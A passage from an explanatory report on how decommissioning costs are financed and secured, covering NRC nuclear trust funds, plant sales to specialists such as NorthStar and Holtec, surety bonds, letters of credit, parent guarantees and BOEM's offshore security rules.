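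The 2 percent limit does not protect against this. It stops an owner from assuming that shares will keep rising quickly, but the calculation starts from the fund's current market value, however inflated that may be. For example, the $561 million fund for Calvert Cliffs 1 in Maryland was projected to grow to $680 million by 2034, compared with a minimum of $518 million. If the fund had lost a quarter of its value at the end of 2024, the projection would have fallen to about $510 million, slightly below the minimum, at least before counting any earnings after closure.

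The 2008 financial crisis produced shortfalls of this kind. US share prices fell by more than a third that year, and in June 2009 the NRC contacted the owners of 18 nuclear plants about how they would make up the shortfalls. Some provided guarantees from their parent companies. The recovery in share prices also helped, and owners happened to have time to benefit from it because no American power reactor closed permanently until 2013. A similar fall just before a wave of closures would leave owners much less time.

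The Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticized the NRC's oversight in 2012. It compared the NRC's formula with site-specific estimates for 12 reactors and found that for five of them the formula covered only 57 to 76 percent of the estimated cost. It also objected that the NRC wasn't checking whether trustees followed the NRC's investment rules.

The NRC answers that the formula's minimum is meant to assure that owners have "the bulk of the funds", not to equal the actual cost. The 2026 staff review repeats this answer. It supports using the formula as an early savings target, but is less reassuring for a competing generator whose plant closes suddenly, because the owner may have no other income to pay the rest.

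### Britain and Germany

In the United States, the owner has to make up a shortfall, but in Britain taxpayers have done so for the Nuclear Liabilities Fund, which pays to decommission the eight nuclear stations that EDF, the French state-owned power company, took over from British Energy. When the government rescued British Energy in the early 2000s, it agreed to cover any deficit in the fund. The National Audit Office reported in 2022 that the government had put in £5.1 billion in 2020–21 and expected to add another £5.6 billion the following year.

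The British shortfall arose because the estimated cost of decommissioning had roughly doubled since the mid-2000s, while most of the fund sat in a government account that paid little interest. Investing cautiously kept the fund from losing money, but its returns could not keep up with the rising cost. An American fund held entirely in Treasury bonds would have the same weakness unless its owner paid in more.

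In 2017 Germany's nuclear power companies paid about €24 billion into a new state fund, which took over responsibility for financing the storage and final disposal of their waste. The payment included a risk premium of about 35 percent on top of the basic amount, in case the work cost more than expected. The companies still have to pay for dismantling their reactors and packaging the waste.

The German government collected the money while the companies could still pay, so it no longer risks one of them failing before the country has a permanent repository. In return, the companies that paid the premium are no longer liable for storage and disposal. If the premium proves too small, German taxpayers will have to cover the difference, whereas an American owner still owes the full cost of decommissioning after its trust fund runs out.

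## How nuclear trust money is released and spent

Once a plant closes, its owner starts spending the trust fund. The owner could spend the money on the wrong things, or spend it properly and still run out before the work is finished. The NRC tries to control both risks by releasing the money in stages and requiring a yearly account of what remains.

### Withdrawals

The NRC's withdrawal rule, in eCFR's *Termination of license*, lets an owner spend 3 percent of the formula amount on planning. The owner may spend another 20 percent once it has sent the NRC its two closure certifications and 90 days have passed since the NRC received its decommissioning report. Before spending any more, it must give the NRC a site-specific cost estimate.

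For the Texas reactor with a formula minimum of $418 million, the first stage would release about $12.5 million and the second about $84 million. The percentages apply to the formula amount, so even if the fund had grown to $600 million, the owner could spend only about $96 million before submitting a site-specific estimate. But the decommissioning report must now include that estimate, so a complete report meets the requirements for the second and third stages together. The stages mainly limit spending before closure and in the first months after it.

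Every withdrawal must also meet three conditions. It must pay for legitimate decommissioning, as the NRC defines it. It must leave enough money to put the reactor in safe storage and keep it there if something unexpected happens. It must not stop the owner from making up any shortfall in the money needed to finish the work and end the license. The money kept for safe storage gives the owner a fallback, which is to stop work, secure the site and wait for the fund to grow.

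The NRC's definition of decommissioning covers only radiological work, so an owner needs an exemption to spend trust money on storing fuel or restoring the site. The NRC has never received a request for any other kind of exemption, according to NRC OIG's *Assessment of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight* (2025), a review that the agency's internal watchdog commissioned. Because of these exemptions, a fund may appear to have a surplus when some of that money will go to spent fuel.

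Owners generally don't have to tell the NRC before they withdraw money for decommissioning. Only two owners must, under special conditions in their licenses. For the others, the agency relies mostly on reports and inspections after the withdrawal.

### The yearly report

By March 31 each year, the owner of a closed reactor must report what it spent in the previous year and in total, what remains in the fund, and an estimate of the cost to finish decommissioning. The estimate must reflect any difference between actual and expected spending during the year. The owner must also report changes to its trust agreement or other financial assurance.

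If the remaining money, its permitted growth and any other assurance do not cover the cost of finishing decommissioning, the report must include additional security for the difference. This is stricter than the rule for operating reactors, whose owners normally have two years to correct a shortfall. The rule for spent fuel is looser and only requires an owner that is short of money to submit a plan for obtaining it.

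In February 2026, the NRC staff reported that all 23 reactors in decommissioning had adequate funding. Their trust funds held about $11.5 billion at the end of 2024. Six of them nevertheless had less money than their owners expected to need for the remaining radiological work, according to the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Power Reactor Licensees in Decommissioning*:

| Reactor | Balance | Remaining cost |
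|---|---|---|
| Fermi 1, Michigan | $3.1 million | $27.5 million |
| Peach Bottom 1, Pennsylvania | $179 million | $259 million |
| Three Mile Island 1, Pennsylvania | $633 million | $892 million |
| Three Mile Island 2, Pennsylvania | $795 million | $843 million |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | $694 million | $744 million |
| San Onofre 2, California | $1,221 million | $1,248 million |

At Fermi 1, a $35 million guarantee from DTE Energy covers the gap. At Peach Bottom 1, the owner relies on a charge to electricity customers that can rise if the fund falls short. The staff also counted future earnings, which presumably cover the gaps at the other four plants. Three Mile Island 1 has the largest gap, and its fund would need to grow at 2 percent for about 17 years, with no withdrawals, to close it. Its owner did not expect to finish decommissioning until 2081, so assuming that growth is reasonable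 as long as the plant stays in storage.

### Selling the plant with its trust fund

A power company may sell a plant to a decommissioning specialist instead of dismantling it itself. With the NRC's consent, the buyer takes over the license, the cleanup obligation and the trust fund. It hopes to profit by doing the work for less than the money available. The plant may sell for almost nothing, because the expected cost of the cleanup may be about as large as the fund.

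The Vermont Public Utility Commission's *Order Approving Acquisition of Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, Inc. by NorthStar Decommissioning* (2018) allowed the power company Entergy to sell its closed Vermont Yankee plant to NorthStar, a demolition company. Entergy had planned to leave the plant in storage until at least 2053 before dismantling it. NorthStar promised to start by 2021 and to finish everything except the spent fuel storage area by 2030.

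NorthStar expected to spend $498 million on radiological work, $288 million on spent fuel and $25 million on restoring the site. In March 2018 the plant's two trust funds together held about $591 million. NorthStar planned to cover the rest with investment growth and damages from the federal Department of Energy, which had broken its contract to remove the spent fuel.

NorthStar's profit depends on a schedule of more than 900 tasks, each with a fixed price that includes 10 percent for contingencies. If NorthStar expects a task to cost $10 million, it withdraws $11 million from the trust when payment is due. If the work then costs $8 million, NorthStar keeps the other $3 million, and if it costs $13 million, NorthStar must find $2 million elsewhere. Any money left in the decommissioning trust at the end goes to a local utility for the benefit of electricity consumers, but NorthStar may keep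 whatever is left of the separate money for site restoration.

This gives NorthStar a strong reason to work efficiently. It also lets the company withdraw profit from the early tasks before anyone knows what the later ones will cost. If NorthStar overestimated the cost of the early tasks and underestimated the cost of the later ones, it could collect profits for several years and then be unable to finish.

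### The extra security in Vermont

The state agencies negotiated several kinds of additional security before they supported the sale:

| Security | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Support agreement from NorthStar's parent | Up to $140 million | Decommissioning and site restoration if other money runs short |
| Site restoration fund, topped up by Entergy | $60 million | Site restoration only |
| Escrow account | $55 million | Reserve that NorthStar can use only with state approval |
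| Pollution insurance | $30 million | Unknown or poorly understood non-radiological contamination |
| Guarantee from Orano, the contractor dismantling the reactor | $25 million | Completing the work, at least until the reactor vessel has left the site |
| Letter of credit | $25 million | Completing the work if NorthStar starts or finishes late |

NorthStar agreed to put $30 million into the escrow account at the start and to add the other $25 million by depositing 10 percent of later payments from the trust. This keeps some of the early profit available for later problems. NorthStar also had to provide performance bonds or similar assurance on about $400 million of subcontracted work and send the state monthly spending summaries.

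The NRC added its own protections. It prohibited NorthStar from canceling or changing the $140 million support agreement without NRC consent (VTDigger, 2018). It also required a $4.3 million performance bond for fuel costs if NorthStar had no settlement with the Department of Energy by 2022, rising to $9.3 million if it still had none by 2024.

The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, argued that all this would still be too little if workers found serious contamination. The largest item in the table is a $140 million promise from NorthStar's parent, which had operating income of only $30 million in 2015 and would have needed almost five years of such income to pay in full. Witnesses for the state questioned whether the parent could pay, even after a private equity firm bought it and reduced its debt. The Vermont Public Utility Commission accepted that this risk remained but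 decided that demanding more might stop the sale.

Entergy was far richer, with total assets of nearly $46 billion, but it owned the plant through a subsidiary and had guaranteed only up to $40 million for decommissioning and fuel storage, plus another $20 million for site restoration. The new owner was financially weaker but promised more. Vermont therefore got a better deal than it would appear from comparing the two companies' balance sheets, though the new owner's $140 million promise is worth much less if the company fails.

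The commission also thought waiting was risky. Storage gives a fund time to grow and may reduce costs, but nobody can be sure what the work will cost in 2053 or who will be available to do it. The people paying for any mistake would probably not have used the plant's electricity. NorthStar had never led the decommissioning of a commercial reactor, but it hired Orano, which had cut up a similar reactor in Germany, and a company with its own disposal site in Texas.

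The work at Vermont Yankee appears to be on schedule so far. The NRC listed 2030 as the expected completion date. At the end of 2024, the fund held $114 million, and the remaining radiological costs were $72 million. These figures exclude the spent fuel.

### Holtec and Pilgrim

Holtec, a nuclear equipment and services company, bought the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts from Entergy in 2019. The state's *Settlement Agreement* gives the price as a "nominal cost", although Pilgrim's trust fund held at least $979 million at the end of that year. Massachusetts challenged the sale before the NRC and in court because it feared Holtec lacked the money to clean the site and store the fuel safely, according to AP's *Deal reached in dispute over sale of Pilgrim nuclear plant*.

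The state dropped its challenges in June 2020 in return for extra security. Each year, Holtec must forecast how much will be in the fund when it finishes the main cleanup and the NRC releases most of the site. If the forecast is below $193.3 million in 2019 dollars, Holtec must make up the difference within 30 days of filing its annual report. It would first use money equivalent to its damages from the Department of Energy, then other money, a parent guarantee or a letter of credit. After the release, a second minimum of initially $38.4 million applies, to pay for removing the fuel and clearing the storage area.

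Holtec also had to buy $30 million of pollution insurance and make most large subcontractors post performance bonds for at least 25 percent of their contracts. The agreement exempted the existing contract for cutting up the reactor, which is one of the hardest parts of the job.

The minimum balance is useful because it requires Holtec to add security while there is still money in the fund. But the requirement depends on Holtec's own forecast, so an optimistic estimate could delay the top-up until the money is nearly gone. Massachusetts can check for an optimistic estimate using the monthly project reports, which compare budgeted and actual costs.

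Pilgrim is also weaker evidence than Vermont Yankee that specialists work quickly. In 2020, Holtec expected to finish the $1.13 billion cleanup in 2027, according to ENR's *Holtec Settles Legal Battle with Massachusetts Over $1B Nuclear Plant Cleanup*. A later Holtec presentation gives 2035 for the release of most of the site, when the company expects to have $246.9 million left. That is above the state's minimum, but the minimum is in 2019 dollars, so the margin is smaller than it looks if the forecast is in current dollars. Holtec expects $75.3 million to remain after the fuel leaves in 2063 and the licenses end.

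The delay is still much shorter than the decades a plant can spend in storage. The main financial risk is that Holtec must keep paying staff, guards and insurers while it works, without income from electricity.

### Parades, softball and a fashion show

In 2023 and 2024, NRC inspectors found that Holtec had spent $266,000 of trust money on matters other than decommissioning. The four violations were at plants where Holtec Decommissioning International ran the work:

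| Plant | Amount | What the money paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim, Massachusetts | $84,000 | A Chamber of Commerce sponsorship, Thanksgiving celebrations and July 4 parades |
| Indian Point, New York | $63,000 | Recipients including youth baseball and softball teams, a school fashion show, a golf outing and a parade |
| Oyster Creek, New Jersey | $62,000 | Expenses that the NRC did not accept as legitimate decommissioning |
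| Palisades, Michigan | $57,000 | Community donations and wrongly coded project bills |

Holtec called the Pilgrim spending an error, according to CAI's *Pilgrim Nuclear misspent 84k in decommissioning funds, feds say* (2024). Its spokesman described the Indian Point payments as charitable support for the local community, according to the newspaper reporter Zambito. The NRC concluded that carelessness had caused the Palisades violation, and Holtec repaid that money. At Pilgrim, the NRC blamed a lack of proper spending controls. It later found another violation involving trust money at Indian Point, but used its discretion under a policy for violations that come to light because of earlier enforcement.

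The misspent $266,000 was less than a hundredth of one percent of the roughly $3.1 billion that the four plants' funds still held at the end of 2024. The way the NRC found the problem is more worrying. After the violations, its inspector general commissioned the accounting firm Crowe to review the agency's oversight, and Crowe found that the inspectors who discovered them had no financial training. The NRC's financial staff checked whether each fund was large enough, but did not examine in detail how owners had spent the money, and they rarely used their spot-check program. The $266,000 is therefore only what the inspectors happened to find, and the full amount misspent is unknown.

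Crowe also compared actual and estimated costs in 62 annual reports from 2020 to 2024 and found that actual costs were higher in 49. Owners gave reasonable explanations in 38 of those cases, such as changes in the timing of work, but gave none in the other 11. In seven of those, costs were at least 25 percent above the estimate, the level at which the NRC normally investigates. An overrun in one year may only mean that the owner did some work early, so these figures do not show that the plants will exceed their total budgets.

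Even the special conditions on withdrawals had gaps. NRC staff knew of only one plant that had to give notice of withdrawals, and Crowe found the second. One notice Crowe examined said little more than that the money was for radiological decommissioning.

The NRC OIG report, which Crowe completed in August 2025, judged the NRC's oversight adequate. It suggested closer checks on spending, financial training for inspectors, written procedures, and a list of plants with special conditions. NRC staff told Crowe that writing the procedures would take more effort than it was worth. The inspector general published the findings in November without formal recommendations. The report's judgment seems fair for the NRC's checks on whether the funds are large enough, but too generous for its checks on what they pay for.

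### Plants that return to service

Rising demand for electricity, partly from data centers, has led the owners of three closed plants to try to restart them. Palisades formally returned to operational status in August 2025, which allowed its owner, Holtec, to receive fuel and prepare to run it. Constellation plans to restart Three Mile Island 1 as the Crane Clean Energy Center, and NextEra plans to restart Duane Arnold.

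A restart does not release the trust money, because the plant will still need decommissioning when it closes again. The owner cannot use the fund for repairs or new equipment needed to run the reactor. If the restart succeeds, the owner earns money from electricity again and the fund has more time to grow. That could help at Crane and Duane Arnold, whose funds did not cover their remaining costs at the end of 2024. If it fails, the owner still has the cleanup obligation and whatever remains in the fund.

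A company may have the same people looking after a closed plant and preparing it to reopen. It can charge the trust only for looking after the plant, but the two kinds of work are hard to separate. Holtec kept withdrawing money from the Palisades fund after it decided to pursue a restart. It told the NRC that it was reimbursing itself for earlier decommissioning work, and provided the dates and amounts.

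The NRC separated its staff's work on the restart from their work on decommissioning, and used a license condition to control how the restarting plant used its trust. But Crowe found no general rule requiring owners to explain withdrawals after switching from decommissioning to a restart. Crowe suggested requiring owners to notify the NRC of every withdrawal during that period, before the same problem arose at Crane and Duane Arnold.

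## Surety bonds, letters of credit and company guarantees

Offshore regulators rely more on promises from sureties, banks and parent companies than on trust funds. The operator can then use its money elsewhere, but the security is only as reliable as the company that made the promise.

### From application to claim

An operator usually applies for a surety bond through a broker. The surety studies the operator's accounts and decides whether to issue the bond, what premium to charge and how much collateral to take. The operator then pays the premium every year for as long as it needs the bond.

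In March 2026, for example, WYOTEX Offshore sent BOEM a $651,942 bond to cover a lease in the Brazos Area, off Texas, with Evergreen National Indemnity Company as the surety. BOEM (2026) confirmed five days after receiving the bond that it met the agency's regulations. If the work on that lease costs $1 million, Evergreen still owes no more than $651,942.

Before issuing a bond, the surety has the operator sign an indemnity agreement. The operator promises to repay whatever the surety pays out, and normally also to hand over collateral if the surety asks for it. Sureties often make the operator's owners or sister companies sign as well. This makes a surety bond more like credit than insurance, because the surety expects to get its money back, whereas an insurer expects to bear some losses and sets its premiums to cover them. But a claim is most likely when the operator is insolvent and cannot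 repay the surety.

If the operator defaults, the surety can choose whichever costs less: paying the government the amount of the bond or arranging the work itself. On a $10 million bond, the surety saves $3 million if it can hire a contractor to do the job for $7 million. If the job will cost $15 million, the surety does better to pay the $10 million, and the government must cover the remaining $5 million.

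A surety may also dispute the claim. In a proceeding opened in 2011 and related to the 2003 bankruptcy case of the oil company Tri-Union Development, the government and the surety Greenwich Insurance each asked the court to rule in its favor, according to the *Memorandum Opinion* of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas.

### What a bond costs

In March 2026, BOEM estimated that if it fully enforced its 2024 rule, it would hold $7.02 billion of security, and companies would pay $566.65 million a year in premiums. The average price is therefore

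$566.65 million ÷ $7.02 billion = 8.1 percent a year

At an annual premium of 8 percent, a $200 million bond for decommissioning a platform costs $16 million a year. After twelve and a half years, the operator has spent $200 million on premiums and still has to pay for all of the decommissioning. The same payments into a trust fund would have left it with $200 million plus investment earnings. But the bond covers the full $200 million from the first day, when the trust fund would be almost empty.

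An operator can combine a bond with a trust fund. The NRC's rules for uranium enrichment plants and certain other users of nuclear material, in eCFR's *Financial assurance and recordkeeping for decommissioning*, let a company pay into a trust every year and reduce its bond as the trust grows, so its premiums fall over time.

The price also depends on the operator's credit. BOEM looked separately at companies rated BB+, BB or BB− by the rating agency S&P, just below the level at which the 2024 rule excuses a company from posting security. They had about $327 million of liabilities and would pay $13.7 million in premiums, or 4.2 percent. BOEM multiplied the liabilities in each group by the average share of companies with that rating that default within a year:

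(0.27% × $54.2 million) + (0.44% × $205.4 million) + (0.87% × $67.4 million) = $1.6 million

The premiums are therefore more than eight times the expected loss, and BOEM calls them "an unjustifiable burden". Its calculation may even overstate the loss, because it assumes that every default leaves the government with the full cost. But the calculation covers only one year, and a company rated BB today may have a much lower rating when its platforms need removing. S&P's average one-year default rate for companies rated B− was 8.73 percent, so a premium of 8 percent doesn't look excessive for a company that weak.

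BOEM's 8 percent is also a forecast, and at least one company has paid much less. In 2024, W&T Offshore, a Houston oil and gas producer, spent $7.5 million on its surety bonds, or 1.6 percent of the $463.3 million they totaled at the end of the year. W&T already had its bonds, whereas BOEM was estimating prices in a market that would have to supply billions of dollars more. Still, at W&T's rate, security of $7.02 billion would cost about $114 million a year instead of $567 million, and companies would save proportionally less from BOEM's proposal to reduce the security it requires.

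Under the 2024 rule, a company that wants to suspend BOEM's demand for security while it appeals must post an appeal bond for the same amount. For a $20 million demand and a two-year appeal, premiums at 8 percent a year would come to $3.2 million, which the company would not get back even if it won. BOEM now proposes to drop this requirement. That would make appeals cheaper for companies with a good case, but it would also let a failing company delay posting security by filing a weak appeal.

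Some companies may struggle to get a bond, especially when decommissioning is close. BOEM therefore proposes to accept a decommissioning contract or schedule instead, if the company will finish the work within a year and can show that it has set aside enough money. A company that misses the deadline would have ten days after notice from BOEM to provide the original security. A surety that would not issue a bond before the delay is unlikely to issue one in the ten days after that notice, so the proposal depends on whether the company has put the money out of reach of its other creditors.

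### Cancellation and replacement

A bond would be of little use if the surety could cancel it as soon as the operator got into trouble. Under the NRC's rules for enrichment plants and similar facilities, a bond with a fixed term must renew automatically unless the surety gives at least 90 days' notice. The operator then has 30 days to provide a replacement that the NRC accepts. If it doesn't, the surety must pay the full amount into a trust before the bond expires, even without proof that the operator has defaulted.

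This protects the NRC when a company's finances are getting worse. A surety can leave if another will take its place. Otherwise it must pay in full or stay, so it has good reason to examine the company carefully before issuing the bond.

An offshore operator can arrange a bond from a new surety before asking BOEM to release the old one. In a letter about bonds for Throckmorton Energy, the broker Alliant Insurance Services enclosed a bond from SiriusPoint America Insurance Company to replace one from RLI Insurance Company as of February 12, 2026. It asked for a letter releasing the RLI bond once BOEM had accepted the new one. BOEM may also cancel a bond because the operator has done the work, as it did with a $13.1 million bond after W&T met its decommissioning obligations.

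### Letters of credit

The government has less to prove with a letter of credit than with a surety bond. When it demands payment, it usually states in writing that the operator has defaulted, but the bank does not investigate whether this is true. The government can get its money quickly, and any dispute over whether it was entitled to the money comes later. The NRC's cancellation terms give a surety bond some of the same advantage.

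Letters of credit can put more strain on the operator's finances. A bank will often count the letter against the amount it will lend the operator, or ask for cash to back it. An operator that uses most of its credit line for decommissioning security has less credit left to pay for drilling or to get through a fall in the oil price.

The bank that issues a letter of credit may also fail. Lexon Insurance issued decommissioning bonds for Linder Oil and required collateral. Linder provided $9,985,500 in letters of credit from a Louisiana bank that later closed, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Lexon Insurance Company, Incorporated v Chevron U.S.A. Incorporated*. Lexon still had to pay when Linder defaulted, and the law firm Liskow reports that Lexon could not recover the money from former owners of the lease. The bonds therefore protected the government, but the letters of credit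 did not give Lexon the same protection.

### W&T Offshore and its sureties

An indemnity agreement can turn a bond into something close to a cash deposit if it lets the surety demand collateral for the full amount. W&T and several of its sureties have been in court over such demands since August 2024. W&T Offshore listed them in its accounts for that year:

| Surety | Bonds issued | Cash collateral demanded |
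|---|---|---|
| Endurance and Lexon | $55.0 million | $55.0 million |
| U.S. Specialty | $111.0 million | $23.0 million |
| U.S. Fire | $93.5 million | $93.5 million |
| Pennsylvania Insurance | $11.3 million | $11.3 million |
| Philadelphia Indemnity | Not listed | $71.0 million |

W&T put the total at about $255 million. The demand from Endurance and Lexon still included the $13.1 million bond that BOEM had canceled.

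The sureties argue that W&T signed indemnity agreements requiring it to provide collateral and broke them by refusing. Pennsylvania Insurance also claims about $0.4 million in unpaid premiums. W&T says that when it sued Endurance and Lexon, it had paid all the premiums it had agreed with them and its finances had not materially changed. It argues that the agreements do not allow unreasonable demands. It also accuses the insurers of meeting in 2024 and conspiring to raise premiums and collateral, according to Oil & Gas 360.

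Whatever the agreements allow, requiring collateral for the full amount removes most of the reason to buy a bond. W&T would have to deposit as much cash as if it had prepaid for the work, and keep paying premiums. But a surety without collateral also takes a real risk, because if W&T failed, the surety would probably have to compete with other unsecured creditors for whatever was left.

Each surety also has a reason to demand collateral before the others do, much as depositors rush to withdraw from a shaky bank, because cash that W&T gives to one surety is not available to the rest. Meeting one demand may therefore provoke more. W&T made this argument itself, and its cash holdings suggest it was right to worry. In June 2026 it had $150.7 million in unrestricted cash (W&T Offshore, 2026), much less than the sureties had demanded in total.

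Regulators can set off the same process by accident. BOEM acknowledges that formally demanding more security may trigger clauses it doesn't know about in a company's loan or surety agreements. It proposes to let companies agree on a payment schedule before it sends the demand.

So far, the courts have mostly favored W&T. By June 2025, W&T had settled with two sureties, and a magistrate judge had recommended denying two others an injunction for more than $100 million in collateral, *Offshore* reported. In March 2026, Judge Andrew Hanen followed the recommendation and denied the two insurers, U.S. Fire and Pennsylvania Insurance, a preliminary injunction for about $105 million (Sine 2026, *Insurers denied $105 million in collateral from Texas oil driller*). The magistrate had called their allegations "speculation" (Martínez 2026, *Oil Co. Needn't Give $105M To Bond Insurers, Judge Rules*).

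A preliminary injunction would have forced W&T to hand over the cash before trial. The court's denial does not settle whether W&T owes the collateral under its contracts. The lawsuits were still going on in August 2026, and W&T's management said the company's own claims could reach hundreds of millions of dollars if it won, which antitrust law would then triple. Management based that estimate partly on a preliminary report by W&T's own experts.

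A surety had more success in November 2026, when a federal judge in Texas ordered an oil company and a related entity to post nearly $28 million in collateral and pay more than $375,000 in damages for breaking their indemnity agreements. The judge called the company's position a "Hail Mary attempt to avoid a default" judgment, according to Patti (2026). Courts enter default judgments against parties that fail to defend a case properly, so the order is weak evidence of how W&T's fully contested case will end. It does confirm that courts will enforce these agreements. But a surety needs the collateral before the operator runs out of money, and W&T's sureties have already spent two years trying to get it.

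### Bonds with two beneficiaries

A company that buys an old offshore lease may have to provide security for the same wells twice, once to BOEM and once to the seller, who could have to pay for the decommissioning if the buyer fails. BOEM has found evidence that sellers now require buyers to provide surety bonds or put money in a trust at the time of the sale.

A dual-obligee bond names a second beneficiary, so it can protect both the government and the seller. At an annual premium of 8 percent, two separate $10 million bonds would cost the buyer $1.6 million a year, while one shared bond would cost $800,000. BOEM could already accept these bonds. In June 2024, for example, it received a $5,075,000 "multi-obligee" bond from W&T for a lease in the South Marsh Island area, replacing an earlier bond (BOEM 2024). Its 2026 proposal would add dual-obligee bonds by name to its list of acceptable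 security.

A shared bond still provides only one fixed sum. Suppose a $10 million bond covers an old platform that will cost $8 million to remove and new wells that will cost $6 million to plug. The seller is liable for the platform but not for the wells, which the buyer drilled after the sale. If the buyer fails and the seller uses $8 million from the bond to remove the platform, only $2 million remains for the wells, and the government may have to pay the other $4 million. If the government instead uses the bond for the wells first, the seller will have to pay $4 million towards removing the platform. The bond therefore needs to state who can claim first and for what work.

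### The NRC's test for parent guarantees

A parent guarantee costs an operator much less than a surety bond, since it need not pay an outside company a premium or give it collateral. The parent must pass one of two financial tests in eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 30*:

| Requirement | Test based on accounts | Test based on bond rating |
|---|---|---|
| Financial health | At least two of: total liabilities less than 2 times net worth; net income plus depreciation, depletion and amortization more than 10 percent of total liabilities; current assets more than 1.5 times current liabilities | Latest unsecured bonds rated at least BBB− by S&P or Baa3 by Moody's |
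| Size | Net working capital and tangible net worth each at least 6 times the amount guaranteed | Total net worth at least 6 times the amount guaranteed |
| Minimum tangible net worth | $21 million | $21 million |
| Assets in the United States | 90 percent of all assets, or 6 times the amount guaranteed | Same |

Net working capital is current assets minus current liabilities, so it measures what a company could raise fairly quickly. Tangible net worth leaves out assets such as patents and brands. The parent cannot count the value of the nuclear plant in either test, which makes sense because a closed plant is mostly a liability. The amount guaranteed includes the parent's guarantees for all its nuclear facilities, so the parent cannot use the same $600 million of net worth to support a separate $100 million guarantee for each of three plants.

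Under the test based on accounts, a company would need net working capital and tangible net worth of $840 million each to guarantee the $140 million that NorthStar's parent promised for Vermont Yankee.

The rating test is easier to pass for a company whose value is mostly intangible. A company with a BBB rating could guarantee $100 million with $21 million of tangible net worth and $579 million of intangible assets, if it had enough assets in the United States. If the company fails, those intangible assets may be hard to sell for close to their stated value. NRC staff have considered replacing the ratings with their own judgment of whether a guarantor could pay in full and on time, but the rule still used ratings in August 2026.

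The parent must repeat the test every year. An independent accountant checks the figures against the audited accounts and considers whether off-balance-sheet transactions could make the parent unable to pay. The parent can cancel the guarantee only with 120 days' notice. If the operator has not found other security within the first 90 days, the parent must provide it.

The parent must also set up an empty trust, called a standby trust, before the guarantee takes effect. If the parent becomes insolvent, the NRC can demand that it immediately pay the full guaranteed amount into this trust.

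### BOEM's rules for guarantors

BOEM judges a guarantor by its credit rating. If the guarantor has no rating, BOEM can estimate one from the guarantor's audited accounts. An operator may be able to avoid posting security if its lease contains enough valuable oil and gas, but a guarantor cannot rely on those reserves because they belong to the operator. BOEM also wants a guarantor to have cash or assets it can sell quickly to pay for decommissioning.

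A credit rating estimates how likely a company is to default, but it does not directly account for the size of the guarantee. BOEM's test therefore has no equivalent to the NRC's requirement that a guarantor's net worth be six times the amount guaranteed. The 2026 proposal would also allow guarantors with somewhat lower ratings.

Until 2024, a guarantor had to cover the obligations of every owner and operator on the lease. BOEM may now accept a guarantee limited to a fixed amount or to particular tasks. This should make it easier to find guarantors, since a company might agree to pay for plugging three wells but not for everything its partners might leave behind. A parent company could guarantee the wells, for example, while a surety covered the platform. But the pipelines might then be left uncovered, or the guarantor and the surety might argue about who must pay for a well damaged during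 the platform's removal.

The NRC's rules for enrichment plants and similar facilities are stricter about this. Under them, a company can combine a parent guarantee with a trust it pays into every year, but not with a surety bond or any other security. It also cannot guarantee its own obligations if a parent controls a majority of its voting shares.

### When the parent and operator fail together

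A guarantee is most useful if the guarantor is likely to be solvent when the operator fails. Suppose an operator and its parent each have a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the two risks were unrelated, the chance of both failing in the same year would be 0.25 percent. If the parent failed whenever the operator did, the chance would be 5 percent, twenty times as high.

A parent company is often exposed to the same risks as its operating subsidiary. If an oil company's subsidiary fails because oil prices have collapsed, the parent is probably losing money on its other fields too. The parent may also have lent the subsidiary money or guaranteed its bank loans, in which case the failure adds to the parent's losses. A fall in oil prices can also lead to many claims on a surety at once, but a surety that insures other industries too is less exposed.

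Yearly tests may detect a parent company's financial decline too late. Suppose a parent passes the NRC's test using its accounts for December 2025, then loses most of its value in January 2026. Unless its auditor reports the decline earlier, the parent does not have to report failing the test until the end of March 2027, and the operator has until the end of April to find other security. By then the operator needs to persuade a surety or a bank to take over from a parent widely known to be in trouble.

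The NRC's right to immediate payment also doesn't guarantee that it will receive the money. Bankruptcy normally stops creditors from collecting on their own, and without collateral the NRC might have to share what is left with many other creditors. If unsecured creditors recovered 30 cents on the dollar, a $100 million guarantee would put $30 million into the standby trust.

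## Credit ratings and asset values as tests for requiring security

A regulator can exempt companies from providing security if they are very likely to meet their obligations. BOEM uses two tests to decide which companies to exempt. One is based on the owner's credit rating, and the other compares the value of the oil and gas left in the lease with the cost of cleaning up the lease. Either test has to detect trouble while the company can still get a bond.

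### BOEM's decision sequence

Until 2024, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) used five criteria to decide whether a company operating on the outer continental shelf (OCS), the seabed under federal control, had to provide supplemental financial assurance. They were financial capacity, projected financial strength, business stability, reliability and record of compliance, and the regulation did not specify their weights. ATP Oil & Gas had a waiver from supplemental assurance when it filed for bankruptcy in 2012, and Energy XXI and Stone Energy obtained waivers less than a year before they filed, according to BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2024).

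Some of the old criteria had little to do with whether a company could pay. BOEM found that the number of violations depended on how many structures a company had and did not reliably indicate its financial health. Years in business could also be misleading, since a newly created subsidiary may have plenty of money and experienced staff. The main financial measure, net worth, came from the balance sheet and was of little use for predicting future cash flow.

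The 2024 rule replaced the five criteria with a shorter series of questions about each lease:

1. Does the company have an investment-grade credit rating, meaning at least BBB− from S&P or Fitch, or Baa3 from Moody's? If the agencies disagree, the highest rating counts.
2. If it has no rating, do its audited accounts justify an equivalent one? BOEM calculates this "proxy" rating with a credit model from S&P.
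3. Does another current owner of the lease have a good enough rating? This excuses the company only from securing obligations that the two share.
4. Are the proved oil and gas reserves worth more than three times the cost of decommissioning the facilities that produce them?

A company normally doesn't have to provide supplemental assurance if the answer to any of these questions is yes. If every answer is no, BOEM may require security equal to BSEE's P70 estimate.

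A company may ask to provide the security in thirds. The first is due by the deadline in BOEM's letter, or within 60 days if the letter gives none. The second is due within 24 months of the letter and the last within 36 months. If the company misses a deadline, it must provide everything still outstanding within ten days of BOEM notifying it. This option expires in June 2027, after which BOEM can demand the full amount at once.

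A company that passes may leave the government with very little security. BOEM's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* lists the basic bond as $500,000 for a producing lease, or $3 million for all of a company's leases in a region such as the Gulf. If a lease will cost $140 million to decommission, a $500,000 bond covers less than half a percent of that.

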